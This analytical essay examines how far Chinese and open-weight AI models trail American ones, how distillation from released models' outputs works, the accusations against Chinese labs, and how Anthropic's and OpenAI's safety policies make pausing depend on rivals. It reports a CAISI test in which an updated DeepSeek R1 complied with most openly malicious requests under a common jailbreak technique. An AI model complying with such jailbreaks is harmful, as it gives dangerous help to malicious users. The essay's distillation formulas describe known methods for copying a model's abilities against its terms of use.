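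He then argued that even the lower cost was normal, in a calculation quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*. The cost of training a model of given ability had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should cost three to four times less a year later. V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, which he counted as a further factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be on trend. Eight times V3's stated cost is about $45 million, which fits what he said about Sonnet.

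Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and his comparison has a flaw. The Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was an updated version from October 2024, according to *Anthropic CEO: is DeepSeek-R1 a revolution in AI?*, a reply on Hugging Face, so it can't have been seven to ten months older than V3. DeepSeek's own tests against that version were mixed. V3 was clearly better at competition maths (39% against 16% on the AIME) and worse at fixing real software bugs (42% against 51%). A gap of seven to ten months is therefore defensible for practical coding but not for maths.

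He also said little about the method that made R1 work. A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* found it strange that the essay never mentioned R1-Zero, which the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, considered much more important than R1. That seems right, because the worrying discovery for anyone counting on a lead was that reinforcement learning with automatic checks is enough to turn a good general model into a strong reasoner, at least in mathematics.

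Amodei argued that so many companies could suddenly build reasoning models because spending on this kind of training was still tiny. The technique was at a "crossover point" where several companies could afford to do it well, but he expected that to end rapidly as everyone spent more. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems. One reader objected that China could steal the first such models. Another answered that it probably still wouldn't have enough computing power to run them on a competitive scale.

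Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, drew the opposite conclusion, that the restrictions may be speeding up China's progress because a shortage of chips pushes Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. The two readings are partly compatible. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek inventive, but the company published its inventions, and American companies with more chips can use them too.

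R1's development supports Amodei on computing power. Guo and colleagues first tried their reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement. The method worked only on larger models, from 32 billion parameters up to V3's 671 billion. It was cheap for DeepSeek because the company had already paid for V3. If the report of 50,000 chips is correct, DeepSeek's stock was, by Amodei's estimate, within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. R1 showed that a rival with substantial computing power can reproduce a new method within months of its first demonstration, but it didn't show that a rival without that computing power could do the same.

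DeepSeek may also have been fast partly because it had a head start. Its researchers had published the algorithm behind R1 in 2024 and may have been working towards reasoning models before they saw o1. That makes R1 a less clear example of a fast follower, but it doesn't make a leader's advantage more secure. If several laboratories are close to the same discovery, the first to make it will have a short lead whether or not the others learn from it.

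### How far behind are they in 2026?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a narrower test, in which models interpret photos of IKEA furniture assembly and open models trailed by about seven months.

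The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI fitted the same kind of curve as Epoch, but to individual tasks instead of whole tests, and it assumed that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, an extra 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds and GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times. The closest match for V4 Pro among leading American models was GPT-5, which was eight months old at the time.

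DeepSeek's own results were more flattering. On the tests it chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap a third way, using an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. For each new open model, it finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. In June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months old.

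| Estimate | What it compares | On what tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and American models, by training date | His overall judgement | 7–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models, average since January | An index of more than 50 tests | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
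| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | Five equally weighted fields, including unpublished tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model to score as high | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |

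Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro was close to the best American model on well-known public tests, scoring 97% against 100% on one set of competition maths problems and 90% against 96% on graduate-level science. On CAISI's unpublished software-engineering test it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a cybersecurity test 32% against 71%. Tuning and selective reporting by developers probably inflate the public scores, and also affect Epoch's index. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives roughly CAISI's eight, though the match may be partly luck, since the two organisations test different things.

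The same analysis identifies an opposite error, which makes open Chinese models look worse than they are. People who test these models on private questions often rent them from outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and some hosts configure the models badly. That probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI does have an institutional interest, as its job includes helping to secure American leadership in AI. But it fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, a safeguard that DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks lacks.

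The estimates also measure different stretches of time. For each open model, yaroslavvb finds the first closed model to score at least as high. That closed model is usually somewhat better, and so somewhat newer, which makes the lag look short. He also measures on the day the open model comes out, when the lag is smallest. GLM-5.2 had only matched GPT-5.4, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60 on the index against GLM-5.2's 51. Nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach 60. Epoch puts the lag at four months, but closed models usually gain about 15 points a year, so they would take more than six months to cover its average gap of 8 points.

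The choice between measuring Chinese models and open-weight ones accounts for less of the disagreement, because the strongest open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese. The two kinds of estimate would diverge if a leading Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights, or if an American developer published a model near the frontier.

Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese and open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best American models on the market in mid-2026. I put more weight on the upper half of that range for difficult practical work, including cybersecurity, because the unpublished tests are harder to game.

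Amodei's expectation that the crossover point would pass quickly has held up only in part. Chinese developers haven't caught up, and Epoch now estimates a slightly longer lag than it did before, but they remain competitive. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open-weight models.

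A steady lag in months can also hide a large change in what open models can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the newer Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that have made Anthropic so much money. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but they are right that the newer models are more useful. An open model four months behind one that can break into computer networks would also be more dangerous than R1, which was four months behind o1 and let anyone download a model that was good at maths.

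The plan to spend a lead depends on how many of these months a developer could use. The estimates already include the usual amount of copying, so only the months kept in reserve have to be subtracted. If all the leading American developers stopped together and wanted to restart three months ahead of China, a lead of four to eight months would leave them one to five months for safety work. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work for GPT-4. Models that American companies have finished but not released would add some time, since the 2026 estimates compare only models that outsiders can use. A company that stopped alone would have less time, because its American rivals would usually overtake it within two or three months.

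## Distillation: copying a released model from its outputs

Chinese developers seem to stay within four to eight months of the best American models partly through distillation, which trains a weaker model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, so a company that guards its weights perfectly can still lose some of its lead once it sells access to the model.

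Distillation is an ordinary technique. According to Quanta Magazine, a conference rejected the original paper, and Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote it, moved on to other topics. Interest grew when language models became expensive to run. Google unveiled BERT in 2018, and a year later other developers distilled it into a smaller model, DistilBERT, which many companies adopted. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Google used a larger model to train Gemma 3 in a similar way. The current dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

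### How a student copies a teacher

A developer starts by collecting prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as repairing software. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are often the hardest part to get and that typical sets contain about a million. The teacher answers the prompts, ideally showing the reasoning behind each answer. The developer discards the bad answers and trains the student to reproduce the rest, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher.

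If the developer can see the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, the usual loss is:

*loss = α × (error against the correct answer) + (1 − α) × T² × KL(teacher ‖ student)*

The first part is ordinary training on correct answers, and α sets its weight. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each possible token, it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, then adds up the results. A temperature T above 1 flattens both sets of probabilities, so the teacher's less likely choices count for more. The T² factor keeps the two parts in balance when T changes.

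For example, a teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while the student gives 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 1 the KL term is 0.23, and it would be zero if their probabilities matched. The student learns the right answer and that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

A company that sells access to a closed model usually returns only text. The loss is then simpler:

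*loss = −average of log(student's probability for each token the teacher wrote)*

In the example, the teacher writes "Canberra", which the student had given a probability of 60%, so the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. One answer doesn't show what probabilities the teacher gave Sydney or Melbourne. But over many answers to the same question, the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so a large volume of text can make up for not seeing the teacher's probabilities. This is one reason the student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the developer obtains, as *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) points out. It also depends on how much computing power the developer has to train on them.

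Developers also use a stronger teacher model to write new training problems, clean their data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Many American developers hide their models' full reasoning because it is good training material.

### What transfers

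DeepSeek's distillation of R1 is close to a controlled experiment because all the smaller models learned from the same examples, so most of the difference between them comes from the models themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with four of these students, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Model sizes include only the parameters used for each token.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
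|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model a fifth of the teacher's size does almost as well as the teacher on the easier maths. Science knowledge drops much faster, and the smallest student does only a little better on GPQA than guessing among the four options. The table doesn't show how the Qwen models performed before distillation, so we can't tell from it what they gained from the teacher and what they could already do. DeepSeek's own comparison is a better guide to this, and it found that distillation improved the 32-billion-parameter model far more than reinforcement learning did.

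Epoch AI estimated that the student models needed several times less pre-training computation than ordinary models would to reach the same GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for the same MATH scores. This difference suggests that distillation works best for narrow skills. Epoch guessed that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but admitted that the evidence was weak. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, as OpenAI's "mini" models are.

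Distillation may not transfer safety training at all. A student model learns only from the teacher's responses to the prompts used, so if nobody asks the teacher for help with a weapon, its refusals never enter the training data. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a CAISI test in which an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. This is consistent with safety training being lost in distillation, but DeepSeek could have neglected safety training whether or not it had copied another model.

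### The accusations

In 2025, after R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation", according to Just Security.

The most detailed early account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from 23 February. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, by three Chinese developers:

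| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a specific company with high confidence. Its counts are probably sound because it can see its own traffic, but it didn't publish the underlying records and couldn't see what the companies did with the answers. It also competes with all three companies and wants tighter chip controls. Anthropic's largest allegation came later. It says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

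On April 23rd the White House science office reported in a memorandum, NSTM-4, that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter the practice, according to CNAS.

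In September the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some details in the advisory are hard to accept. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Most of the other models listed also came out after R1's first release. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but the agencies don't explain this. The advisory is much better evidence that copying happened than that it produced R1.

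It is unclear whether anyone broke the law, though the word "theft" suggests they did. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) defined distillation as simply prompting one model for outputs that can train another, and described the violation as a breach of the companies' terms of service. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to put offenders on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. By mid-October the government had not listed anyone for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

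The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The closest any of them has come to a defence is DeepSeek's earlier denial that it had deliberately put OpenAI's answers in V3's training data. At meetings in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and offered to act where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. By September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if America tried to hold back its AI models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

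### How much the copying helps

Several people who train models think Washington exaggerates the effect of distillation. One is a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other companies' models. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the main gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute at that stage, because training works best on the kinds of answer the model being trained would produce.

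Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation matters less each year as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He accepts that it helps a lot when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, but thinks the developer then has a "TON of work" left to get near the level of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, since small open models sometimes work better.

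He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have had much effect. But he estimates that the three companies' 16 million exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would make DeepSeek's share roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion tokens is enough to distil R1, so even DeepSeek's share may have been useful, and MiniMax had far more than it needed.

Sources disagree most sharply about Kimi K3. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* adds that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its phrasing resembles Fable's. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to matter. The gap between the two models was 37 days, according to scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which is long enough to add some of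 Fable's answers in the last stages of training but not to build a model around them. K3 calling itself Claude doesn't settle the question, because it could have picked that up from older Claude models.

The opposing case is partly about incentives. CNAS argues that the accused companies are skilled, well funded and in a cutthroat market, so investing this heavily in distillation would be a remarkable mistake if it didn't work. That is a good reason to believe distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the copied data. As CNAS notes, outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

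### Where the seven months come from

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in its 2026 report on automated AI research that countering distillation could add "approximately another 7 months" to an American lead of about eight months. It attributed the figure to "a US industry estimate" but did not name the estimator, describe the method or give a range of uncertainty.

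Anthropic argued in May that America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it both closed the gaps in its chip controls and stopped distillation. It didn't estimate how much each measure would add, so the seven months can't be derived from its figures. Epoch AI also has a figure of seven months, but that is the average gap between American and Chinese models since 2023, which already includes whatever distillation contributed.

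The industry estimate was most likely made by subtracting the actual lag from the lag expected given China's shortage of computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that this shortage should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but they are only about six and a half months behind. It attributes the difference to distillation and cites an IFP estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. IFP's figures fit this, since seven months is about half of eight plus seven. The match doesn't prove that the industry estimate was calculated the same way.

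"Half the gap" and "four times as many chips" are also the same claim in two forms. If America's 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth three and a quarter months, and a fourfold increase is worth six and a half, or half the total. Epoch's "several-fold" saving, at least, is independent of this calculation. On the same scale, a twofold saving would be worth about three months and an eightfold saving nearly ten. Seven months is therefore a reasonable middle guess for what copying contributes, with a wide range.

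A crackdown would probably achieve less than the estimated seven months. That figure is calculated by subtraction, so it includes everything else that makes Chinese models better than expected from their chips, such as clever engineering, published research and any chips missing from the count. A crackdown would also be incomplete, because Chinese developers could still distil from one another's models, or pay people to write training data, which the Zyphra researcher considers slow and expensive but possible. The estimate appears to come from American AI companies, which would benefit from government action against their competitors.

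### What copying does to a lead

Distilling a model requires querying it, so copying can't start until a company releases the model. According to Anthropic, when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The copier benefits only after training a model on the outputs. Epoch AI assumes a new training run takes about three months, and the leader keeps improving its own models during that time.

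A company could avoid this by keeping its best model to itself, but that protects only its lead over the best model anyone else sells. Chinese developers copy models from several companies, and the American agencies list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among them. If OpenAI held back a model about as good as one Anthropic was selling, it would lose revenue and barely slow Chinese developers, who could copy Anthropic's model instead.

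If followers depend on the leader's outputs, that also favours the leader, because they should slow down when it does. A pause should then set the leader back less than its lead in months suggests. The AI 2040 roadmap, a plan for a careful company with a short lead, makes this argument for a world in which Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods. In that world, an early slowdown would give up almost none of the lead, and American companies could go as fast as China would have gone without the leaks.

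The argument is right about when the Americans would be overtaken, but not about when they would be caught. Suppose every American company stopped improving its models on the same day and left the current ones on sale. By 80,000 Hours' figures, Chinese developers would start six and a half months behind and could draw level in about that time by copying. They would then have nothing better to copy and would have to rely on their own computing power. That alone would put them 13 months behind, so they would need about another six and a half months to pull ahead. The Americans would therefore have about 13 months before anyone passed them, twice the measured lead.

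But a company that wanted to restart three months ahead would still have to end its pause after three and a half months, because copying would let the followers advance at full speed until they caught up. Taking the current models off the market might slow the followers sooner, but the companies would lose the income from them.

Even the extra half-year depends on distilled models being unable to surpass the originals. If Lambert and the Zyphra researcher are right, a Chinese developer could start with a distilled model and improve it beyond the original with its own reinforcement learning, without waiting for its computing power to catch up. There are already signs of this. The White House memorandum claimed that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this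 is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

The record so far is only a weak test of whether Chinese companies depend on American outputs. American progress on Epoch's index nearly doubled in speed after April 2024, but Chinese models didn't fall steadily further behind, and in late 2026 the gap was close to its average since 2023. Chinese companies would have sped up this way if they depended on American outputs, but also if they were independent and bought more chips and adopted reasoning models at the same time. No American pause has yet lasted long enough to show which explanation is right.

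A company that pauses alone can't count on any of this. Its American rivals don't distil from each other's models, according to CFR, so its pause wouldn't slow them. Their new releases would also give Chinese developers better models to distil from than the paused company's.

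## Company safety policies that make a pause depend on rivals

A company that pauses alone can expect an American rival to overtake it within two or three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for when they would stop work on a dangerous model. Both sets of rules now make allowances for what rivals do, though Anthropic's original rules made almost none.

### Anthropic's promise of 2023

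In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and set precautions for each. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the matching precautions (Anthropic 2023). It used "scaling" to mean making AI systems more capable through more computing power or better algorithms.

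Under this procedure, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, including during training, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning while a model was still some way from being dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the precautions weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the warning was correct. If it was, training would resume only once the company had the security measures needed for such a model. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

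Anthropic judged a model's danger against what people could already do with tools such as search engines. It deliberately left other companies' language models out of that comparison, explaining in a footnote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said it might loosen the rules substantially in one emergency, if an actor such as a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

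Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an account of its policy for the British government, that it was adopting these rules "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable of them. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

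### A promise that depends on a "significant lead"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these rules in February. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It moved its promises to delay into an appendix on competitors. The wording below comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Its changelog lists no substantive changes to these promises since February.

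- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and will delay until it does.
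- **A competitor has a better precaution.** If Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* correctly reported that Anthropic had dropped its old pledge, but the company kept two narrower ones.

Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant", or give a number of months. It also doesn't say how it would measure a competitor's progress or name an outside judge. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a promise applies and will have to use its best judgement. The promise to pause when ahead requires "clear evidence", so it doesn't bind the company when it is unsure about its rivals, as companies usually are.

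Under Anthropic's definition, a model is "highly capable" only if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that AI tools that only stop progress from slowing down don't count. A model that is dangerous for other reasons, such as an ability to help design biological weapons, doesn't count either. Anthropic has safeguards planned for those dangers, but neither promise to delay covers them.

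The remaining gap is that the appendix doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause when a careless competitor is close behind, although the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the promises don't cover. Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner worried most about this kind of race.

Anthropic owes an explanation if it goes ahead. It may argue that its own models add little danger when other companies' models are already dangerous, which it calls marginal risk analysis. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body, must both approve the report. These requirements are real obstacles, but in the 2023 footnote Anthropic had rejected this kind of argument altogether.

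### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's equivalent policy, *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what would be adequate at the Critical level, so the policy required it to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards. An internal safety group advises on these decisions and a board committee oversees them, but OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's advice.

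The halt doesn't depend on a lead, but OpenAI gave itself an exception. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement of the new version, the company explained that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
2. acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
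3. judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

OpenAI could often pass the test of overall risk, because once one dangerous system is on sale without safeguards, a second with poor safeguards may add little to the total. The requirement to stay more protective is stricter, but the minimum it sets depends on how careless the other company is. Suppose safeguards could be marked out of ten, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards worth two. OpenAI could then go from eight to three, and so could every other company with the same exception.

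The exception may not last. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it disclosed in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity.

### With a lead of two, six or eighteen months

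Suppose a company has just built a model that crosses its policy's threshold for a pause, and the safety work will take six months. Its nearest rival is careless, advances at a steady pace and releases everything immediately. Suppose also that Anthropic would count three months as a significant lead, and that OpenAI's exception covers its halt on development.

| Policy | Two-month lead | Six-month lead | Eighteen-month lead |
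|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pauses six months, ends four behind | Pauses six months, ends level | Pauses six months, ends twelve ahead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Needn't pause | Pauses three months, or not at all if the rival will get there "soon" | Pauses six months, ends twelve ahead |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halts two months, then may loosen its rules | Halts six months, ends level | Halts six months, ends twelve ahead |

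With a two-month lead, Anthropic's current promise lapses before the pause begins, because a rival two months behind will surely have such a model soon. OpenAI's exception applies only once the rival has released something, so OpenAI would have to use up its whole lead before invoking it. Anthropic's promise ends while the company is still ahead, so its "significant lead" is like the reserve in the budget for spending a lead, except that nobody outside the company knows how large it is.

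With a six-month lead, whether Anthropic had to pause would depend on how it interpreted "soon" and "significant", which its policy does not define. It would not have to pause if it counted six months as soon. Otherwise, if it counted three months as a significant lead, it could end the pause with half the safety work done.

All three policies require the same thing of a company eighteen months ahead, but a company with that lead gives up little by keeping the promise. No American company has shown a lead that long, not even OpenAI with GPT-4. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026 Amodei put the gap between leading American companies at often only a few months, and the gap with Chinese models at six to twelve. By his figures, Anthropic's promise to pause when ahead usually wouldn't apply. Even if every American company became careful, Anthropic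 would still have to decide whether a Chinese developer six months behind would catch up "soon".

Automating research could change this. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that it can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. Three months at that speed would bring fifteen months of progress at the old rate. A company that started two months ahead would finish fourteen months ahead of a rival that hadn't sped up, and could spend six months on safety work without losing its lead. But it would have gained that lead through months of research that OpenAI thinks could move too fast for its current oversight. The lead would also be smaller if the rival had similar tools and sped up too.

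### Is a promise to pause alone worth making?

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that one company's caution doesn't make the world safe. If it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen. Semafor quoted an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulation.

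Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wanted the field to slow down, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The argument is strong against a long pause but much weaker against a short one. A company that stops for a year while its rivals carry on will probably lose customers and may no longer have models worth studying. For the first few months, however, it keeps its staff, its best model and the income from models already on sale, as Anthropic assumed in its 2023 plan for a pause. Investors may not react badly either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was holding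 back its next model.

Some critics had never believed the original promise. Well before the rewrite, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argued that the company's presentation of the policy was "misleading in practice", because the text didn't strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to make one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about OpenAI's framework, saying that it "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

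In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who took "significant responsibility" for Anthropic's rewrite defended it. The insider wrote that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The insider conceded that people had easily got the impression of a promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A commenter replied by quoting an earlier explanation of such commitments, in which a company delays if its safeguards aren't ready. The commenter thought it would be "kinda weird" if this carried an unstated exception for cases in which others weren't delaying. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also described the old policy as a commitment to pause.

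The critics are right about what the company led people to expect. The 2023 emergency exception was for a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, a far more extreme case than competitors taking fewer precautions. But the insider is right that the board could rewrite the policy, so the promise was only as strong as Anthropic's reluctance to break it in public, which lasted 29 months. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model hadn't crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. The company therefore withdrew the promise as the chance of having to keep it was rising, though the timing doesn't prove that it was escaping an obligation it was about to face.

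A promise to pause only when no competitor is close behind has little value while competitors remain close. A promise to match careful competitors could be more useful, because it doesn't require a lead. But if every company made that promise, they could all be careful or all be careless without breaking it, because each would be waiting for strong evidence about the others. One careless developer near the front would also release all of them from the promise.

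Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether the justification is good enough. Amodei has also proposed that every leading company have embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees. These evaluators could see the unreleased models that competitors can't, and if they were free to report what they saw, each company would have much better evidence about whether the others were being careful.

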